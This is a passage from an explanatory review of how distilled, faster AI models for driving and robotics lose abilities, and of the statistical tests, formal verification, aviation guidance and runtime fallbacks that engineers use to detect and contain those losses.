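In *RAPiD*, Reddy and colleagues reduced their planner's total latency from 101 to 18 milliseconds. Like *RT-VLA*, *RAPiD* reports no test in which latency affects the result, but it gives much more detail about safety. The main tests use nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded drives, and the table shows scores out of 100. In the "reactive" tests, other cars respond to what the planner does.

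| Test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, recorded traffic | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| Hard scenes, recorded traffic | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary scenes, reactive traffic | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| Hard scenes, reactive traffic | 69.2 | 67.3 |

In reactive traffic, the student lost 0.9 points on ordinary scenes and 1.9 on hard ones. This fits the worry that distillation hurts performance more in difficult cases, but the losses are small, and the student lost nothing on hard scenes with recorded traffic.

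Despite its lower scores, the student drove more cautiously on the hard scenes with reactive traffic. Its collision-avoidance score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.920 to 0.931, and it kept safer time margins from other vehicles. Its progress score fell from 0.898 to 0.885. The benchmark's overall score partly penalizes this caution.

This caution did not come from imitating the teacher. At each decision, the student produces 32 possible paths, and a separate network called a critic scores them and selects the highest-scoring one. The researchers had trained the critic to give more weight to safety and comfort than to progress. They tested the student with and without the critic on another set of reactive scenes.

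| Planner | Overall score | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.8 | 0.947 |
| Student, one path | 79.2 | 0.943 |
| Student, 32 paths, random choice | 79.2 | 0.939 |
| Student, 32 paths, critic's choice | 82.1 | 0.955 |

On its own, the student was slightly worse than its teacher at avoiding collisions and 3.6 points worse overall. With the critic, it avoided collisions better than the teacher did. Speed helps here because a fast student has time to consider many paths before the deadline, a benefit that the delay formulas leave out. But Reddy and colleagues did not give the teacher the same critic, and a teacher with a critic might be safer still if it could run in time.

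*RAPiD* is also the only one of these distillation papers that breaks down its results by rare scenario. It uses interPlan, a benchmark that covers eight difficult situations with ten cases each. The table shows five of these situations and includes IDM, a simple rule-based planner.

| Situation | Teacher | Student | IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed vehicles on the road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Construction zone | 9 | 11 | 0 |
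| Jaywalking pedestrians | 26 | 27 | 66 |
| Overtaking | 25 | 26 | 0 |
| Lane change in medium traffic | 21 | 27 | 61 |

The student did at least as well as the teacher in all eight situations. But each situation had only ten cases, so one more success can raise a score by up to 10 points, and most of these differences mean little. The low scores matter more, because they show that a student can keep nearly all of its teacher's ability in rare situations and still be unfit for them. Neither model scored any points with the crashed vehicles, and the rule-based planner did far better with jaywalkers.

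### ActDistill: the same successes, but unknown dangers

A robot arm usually handles stationary objects, so a delay does less harm than on a road. Ye and colleagues distilled two robot models, and the students took about 30 milliseconds per call instead of nearly 50. The student of OpenVLA succeeded in 73.95% of simulated LIBERO tasks, compared with 74.95% for the teacher. It did better than the teacher on long tasks (55.8% against 53.2%) and worse on the other three groups, by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. The student of CogACT scored 0.7 points lower than its teacher on one set of tasks and 0.4 points higher on another.

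On a real robot arm, the OpenVLA student and its teacher each succeeded in 50 of 80 trials, with 20 trials on each of four tasks. Average inference time fell from 10.2 seconds for the teacher to 6.3 seconds for the student. With only 80 trials each, the result is compatible with a true difference in success rate of 15 percentage points in either direction. The student succeeded in two more trials than its teacher on one task and one fewer on each of two others.

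*ActDistill* reports results by task, but not by how rare or dangerous the situation is. A trial counts as a failure whether the arm misses a can or knocks it into someone's hand. The paper doesn't report collisions, contact forces or how the robot behaves when someone reaches into its path. A faster student should be able to react to a reaching hand sooner, but this is an advantage only if it recognizes the hand as well as its teacher does. The study also doesn't include a student trained without distillation, so it can't show how much of the performance depends on the teacher.

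### What Waymo says about its students

Waymo's robotaxis are the largest public example of distilled models driving in real traffic. According to Waymo, the student that drives the car has a similar structure to the teacher, which helps it learn as much as possible from distillation. A separate validation layer in the car checks the paths the student generates.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the validation layer, which itself uses AI, checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo also writes that vision-language models are too slow to control the car in real time and aren't good enough at judging space on their own. Its cars therefore rely on a faster component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions, while the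 vision-language model adds hints about unusual scenes. This resembles *SWIFT*'s division of labor, but with distilled models in the car.

In the earlier post, Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over more than 100 million miles. That is strong evidence that a system with a distilled driver can be safe. But the result is for the whole system, including the sensors, the maps and the validation layer, so we can't tell from it what the student lost. The student could have become worse at handling a rare situation without much effect on the crash rate, either because the validation layer stops the bad paths or because the situation has hardly occurred.

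Neither post gives figures for what the student loses, on average or in rare situations. Both also omit the student's latency and how often the validation layer rejects one of its paths. The rejection rate would be especially informative, because a rise after a new round of distillation would suggest that the student had become worse, even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

Waymo also distills the models it uses to test its driver. Smaller students run its large-scale simulations, and others search driving records for mistakes. If the student that drives and a student that looks for mistakes have both lost the ability to recognize the same rare situation, the tests could miss the problem. Waymo doesn't explain in its posts how it checks for this.

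## How can a hidden loss be found and contained?

A student that fails in one braking scene out of 10,000 will probably pass any test with a few hundred scenes. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if the student never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

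By the same rule, no failures on the 220 simulated routes in *RT-VLA*'s test would show only that the student fails on fewer than about 1 route in 73. Counting every camera image as a trial doesn't solve this problem. A car that processes 20 images per second collects 30,000 in 25 minutes, but most show the same road in the same weather, so they provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would.

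### Comparing the student with its teacher

Finding out whether the student fails more often than its teacher takes even more trials. If the teacher's failure rate is p_T and the student's is p_S, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_T + p_S) / (p_S − p_T)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 trials per model (n). In that many trials, the teacher would fail about 24 times and the student about 47 times. If each trial were a 20-second drive, one simulator running in real time would need 54 days per model.

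Running both models on the same scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed. Only scenes where exactly one model fails help to decide which is better. If the student fails in every scene where the teacher fails, and in as many others, about 79,000 scenes are enough. If the two never fail in the same scene, the number stays at 235,000. Real students probably fall in between. In Awal and colleagues' test on equivalent pieces of code, for example, the teacher was right on about two-thirds of the inputs that the student got wrong. In a closed-loop test, the scenes diverge once the two models act differently.

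Engineers can also test dangerous scenes far more often than they occur. They then estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying the frequency of each kind of scene by the student's failure rate in it, and adding the results. Suppose an overturned lorry appears in one drive out of 10,000. If the student passes 300 simulated encounters with such a lorry, its failure rate there is probably below 1%, so these lorries would cause a failure in fewer than one drive per million. Showing this with ordinary driving would take about 3 million drives without such a failure. But the result depends on the estimate of 1 in 10,000 and on how closely the simulated lorry resembles a real one. It also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to simulate.

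Inspecting disagreements between the teacher and the student mainly reduces the amount of labeling. For example, engineers could run both models on a million unlabeled recordings and have people examine only the 5,000 on which the models choose differently. They can keep doing this after release, because the teacher can process the car's recordings overnight. Many disagreements will be harmless, such as when one model passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. The method's main weakness is that it misses mistakes the models share, since they don't disagree in those cases. In *RAPiD*'s tests, neither the teacher nor the student scored any points in scenes with crashed vehicles.

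Another test that needs no labels is to alter the images and measure how far the planned path moves. Huang and colleagues did this with driving models in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*. When both changes left the same number of pixels, narrowing the view moved the paths 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering the resolution. Engineers could run this test on a teacher and its student to see whether the student has stopped responding to part of the image. The measurements are useful only as a warning, though, because they did not help the researchers rank models of the same type.

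### Stating what the student lost

These tests help only if developers run them and publish the results. Wang argues that papers on distillation usually report what the student keeps and seldom what it loses. A student can match the large model's scores and still lack some of its abilities, because training and testing compare only some of the models' outputs on some inputs.

Wang therefore defines the loss of a particular ability as

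Δ = E[d(teacher's output, student's output)]

where d measures how different the outputs are, and E is the average over inputs that call for this ability. The choice of inputs matters a great deal. Suppose the teacher starts braking 90 meters before an overturned lorry and the student only 50 meters before it. Averaged over scenes with such lorries, the difference is 40 meters. If they make up one scene in 10,000 and the models otherwise brake at the same point, the average over all scenes is 4 millimeters.

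Wang proposes that papers include a Distillation Loss Statement with eight items. Here is a short example for a braking model, with invented figures:

| Item | Braking model |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Emergency braking on motorways, with a latency budget of 50 ms |
| Primary metric | Brakes in time in 10,000 recorded scenes: teacher 98.99%, student 99.03% |
| Critical abilities beyond the metric | Recognizing unusual obstacles, braking in fog |
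| Preservation targets | The teacher's decisions in simulated scenes with unusual obstacles, added to the training data |
| Stress tests | 300 simulated overturned lorries, 300 ordinary obstacles in fog |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Brakes in time for 96 of the lorries (teacher: 264). No clear difference in fog. Not tested at night |
| Accepted losses or intended differences | Brakes less often for plastic bags, as intended. The loss on lorries is not acceptable |
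| Deployment implication | Do not use without a separate radar check for large stationary objects |

Wang answers several objections to the proposal. One is that distillation has always involved losses, so nobody expects a small model to keep everything. Wang replies that this is a reason to name the losses that matter. Wang agrees that for a narrow, low-risk task, the main score may be nearly enough and a very short statement will do. If the teacher belongs to another company, developers may not see its probabilities, but they can still compare its answers, refusals and use of tools with the student's. Some differences are improvements, as when a student doesn't copy a teacher's mistake, so the statement has a place for intended differences.

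The hardest objection is that measuring losses costs money and different developers will do it differently. Wang proposes standardizing the questions and letting each developer set the acceptable limits, since a loss that is harmless in one product may be dangerous in another. This is reasonable, but two developers could then report the same loss and reach opposite conclusions. Developers also choose which abilities to list, so a loss in an ability that nobody lists stays hidden.

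The template compares the student only with its teacher. Adding two more comparisons, one with the student before distillation and one with a model of the same size trained without distillation, would help show whether the distillation run caused a loss or the model was too small.

### What verification can prove

If a network is small enough, software can prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1, two units a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − 2x), and an output of a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

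1. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This limit is too loose.
2. The software splits the range in half. If x is at most 0.5, a is zero and the output is at most 1.
3. If x is at least 0.5, b is zero and the output is again at most 1, which completes the proof.

A large network may need an enormous number of such splits. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) notes that the running time grows exponentially in the worst case. A student may therefore be small enough to verify when its teacher is too large.

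The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers calculated scores for each possible turn in advance and stored them in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, with about 13,000 weights each, to reproduce the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) found that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. They imitate a table instead of a larger network, but the problem is otherwise much the same as in distillation.

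Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. Researchers check ten properties, such as the rule that the system must advise a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. Originally, these took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs completed all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per check. They proved 139 and refuted 47, a quarter of the total, by finding an input that breaks the rule. The same networks had done well in simulation.

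### From single answers to collisions

Even if a network passes all these checks, the aircraft may still collide, because the checks cover only one piece of advice at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop under very favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, another aircraft flying straight at a constant speed, and the system's own aircraft following all advice immediately.

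They divided all possible collisions into more than a million groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, to see whether a normal starting position could lead to it. To keep the number of cases manageable, they rounded the positions, headings and speeds before giving them to the network. Within about a minute, the search usually found a collision that also happened without rounding. In one such collision, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back into that path.

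Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. Earlier, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had verified closed-loop safety for two simplified systems, but Bak and Tran point out that the horizontal one used fixed speeds and smaller networks.

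Random simulation found far fewer of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and the batches averaged 17 collisions each. In another 100 batches, where the aircraft started at different altitudes and the gap between them was closing, the average was only 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches would have had no collisions. A batch with no collisions shows only that the failure rate is below 2 in a million. The backward search finds failures much faster, but doesn't measure how often they would happen in real flights.

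The study doesn't show that compression caused the collisions, because Bak and Tran didn't run the same search on the original table. Some of the failures may come from the table. In one, the system advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but that aircraft was approaching too fast for the turn to work in time. Another looks more like a fault in the networks, because the advice changed abruptly when the direction to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°, although these are the same direction.

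### How large a network can software verify?

The answer depends as much on the network's design and the property as on size. The table shows the 2026 competition results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner.

| Network | Weights | Inputs covered by each property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A whole range of flight situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One picture, each pixel changed by at most 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 proved |
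| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | One view, with the camera moved by, for example, 0.01 millimeters | 93 proved, 6 refuted, 1 undecided |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | One picture, with small changes to between one and all of its pixels | 18 of 18 proved |

Although VGG16 has 138 million weights, each of these proofs covers only tiny changes to a single picture. A proof for one picture doesn't apply to the next, let alone to every view of an overturned lorry. Vision transformers, a more modern design, are much harder to verify. The two in the table have at most 76,000 weights each, while even the very small students that Yu and colleagues tested on rare species have 5.7 million.

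Training a network to be easy to verify can reduce its accuracy. Ordinary networks reach about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but one network in the competition had 83.5%. α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of that network's answers were both right and stable when pixels changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design had 57.2% accuracy, and 35.5% of its answers were provably right and stable.

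The verification software can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, but almost none of the properties in this benchmark are false, so the benchmark would not expose a faulty proof. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

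The competition's new file format allows properties that involve several networks. In principle, engineers could use it to prove that a student's output always stays close to its teacher's. But both networks would have to be small enough to verify, which rules out the teachers that are too slow for a car.

### Storing the exceptions

If a complete table of correct answers exists, a simpler method, which Christensen and colleagues call a Safety Net, can guarantee that a network reproduces it. They run the finished network on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a second table. In use, the system checks this second table first and runs the network only if the input isn't in it.

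They built two of these for simplified, publicly available versions of the collision-avoidance tables. For horizontal turns, the network was right at 99.65% of the points, and the whole system takes up 4.8 MiB. For climbing and descending, the network was right at 97.8% of the points, and the exceptions take up 221 of the system's 223 MiB. On a desktop CPU, the two systems take 20 and 46 microseconds per answer, far less than the one second available. Tables for real aircraft would be much larger.

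The guarantee holds only at the points in the table, and the system rounds every real situation to the nearest point. It also shows only that the system agrees with the table, which may contain mistakes. The biggest obstacle for cars is that nobody can list every possible camera image and the right response to each.

Even ACAS Xu may not need a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the lookup table as a graph of yes-or-no questions that gives exactly the same answers. If this makes the table small and fast enough, there is no reason to accept a neural network's errors.

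### What aviation guidance asks for

Christensen and colleagues describe draft guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that asks developers to verify a model against its requirements at two points. Objective LM-10 covers the trained model, and objective IMP-11 covers the inference model, which is the version that runs on the aircraft. This implies that a developer who prunes or quantizes a student after training has to test it again. Tests of the teacher alone would not meet either objective.

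Another objective, LM-04, requires a numerical limit on the gap between a model's performance in training and on new inputs. EASA acknowledges that the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks. A Safety Net avoids this problem because its error is zero at every point in the table. EASA's proposed next version splits LM-04 into an advance estimate and a later check, and keeps the two verification objectives under new numbers.

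Developers have shown that existing approval procedures can work for some less critical uses of machine learning, such as recognizing runway signs, but Christensen and colleagues note that these procedures are not enough for more critical functions.

### Independent checks and simple fallbacks

Some losses will get through every test, so engineers also try to limit the harm a student can do. Having the car slow down when the student's confidence is low helps only if that confidence falls when the student is wrong. An independent validator, like the one in Waymo's cars, checks each planned path before the car follows it. If a student plans a dangerous path once in 10,000 scenes and the validator misses 1% of those paths, a dangerous path gets through once in a million scenes. But if the same unusual obstacles cause both to fail, the validator might miss half of the dangerous paths, and the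 rate would be one in 20,000. A validator that uses a different sensor is therefore more valuable than one that shares the student's camera and training data.

An older design called Simplex adds a simple, verified controller that takes over when the complex one misbehaves. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a simulated car that combines several of these ideas. A rule-based planner runs 20 times per second and removes any path that comes too close to an obstacle. If a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, the car brakes fully, overriding the rest of the system.

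Simple rules can fail too. Pal's fixed limit of 1.5 seconds leaves plenty of room to stop at Pal's normal driving speed of 8.3 meters per second. At 30 meters per second, it leaves 45 meters, but a car that can brake at 8 meters per second squared needs 56 meters to stop. The car would hit a stationary lorry at about 48 kilometers per hour. Pal plans to replace the fixed limit with one that depends on speed.

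The fallback may also have no good response to the situation the student couldn't handle. The rule-based planner in *RAPiD*'s tests scored zero around crashed vehicles and in construction zones. The usual last resort is to stop, but Pal points out that stopping isn't always the least harmful choice. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops next to a burning vehicle is still in danger.

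Pal's tests can't show how well the rules work with real sensors. The simulator gives the planner the exact position of everything within 60 meters, including pedestrians hidden behind trucks, so the planner never misses an obstacle for the reasons a camera-based model would.

### Asking a slow model for advice

The same car also uses a large model in the background, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. It has 10 billion weights, most of them stored here in 4 bits, and typically takes 10.9 seconds to answer on a consumer graphics card. The large model may choose among the paths that the planner has approved, and a separate veto is supposed to check any emergency request that goes beyond them.

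Pal examined the records of 36 drives, with 39,207 control steps in all, and found that the system often did not work as intended:

- The veto never triggered, because the software turned requests to brake or swerve into ordinary menu choices before they reached it.
- The car followed the default path, which keeps to its lane, on 91% of the steps.
- It spent 23% of the steps waiting for the large model to suggest a way out of a blockage. Five of its eight requests never produced a usable plan.
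- It acted on advice about scenes several seconds old without checking whether the advice still applied.

The requests failed partly because the software cut off prompts after 1,200 characters, which removed the instructions at the end. The large model often interpreted the scene correctly, but its conclusions did not reliably reach the controls.

To deal with old advice, Pal plans to calculate how soon another road user could reach the car:

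t = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a

Here d is the distance to the other road user, v is the speed at which the gap is closing and a is the greatest expected acceleration. If t is shorter than the time the large model took to answer, the system discards the advice. Suppose a parked vehicle 50 meters away could pull out and accelerate by 3 meters per second every second. It could reach the car in 5.8 seconds, so advice that took 10.9 seconds is useless. With that delay, the advice remains valid only if no such vehicle is within 178 meters. A model this slow could help a car get past a blockage on an empty road but would rarely be useful in moving traffic.

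The veto's failure also shows why engineers should test the protection separately from the driving. A car with a disconnected validator can still complete many drives without an accident if nothing dangerous happens. Engineers can test the protection by sending dangerous paths through the complete system and counting how many it blocks. If it blocks all of 300 independent examples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, but only for the kinds of danger they included.
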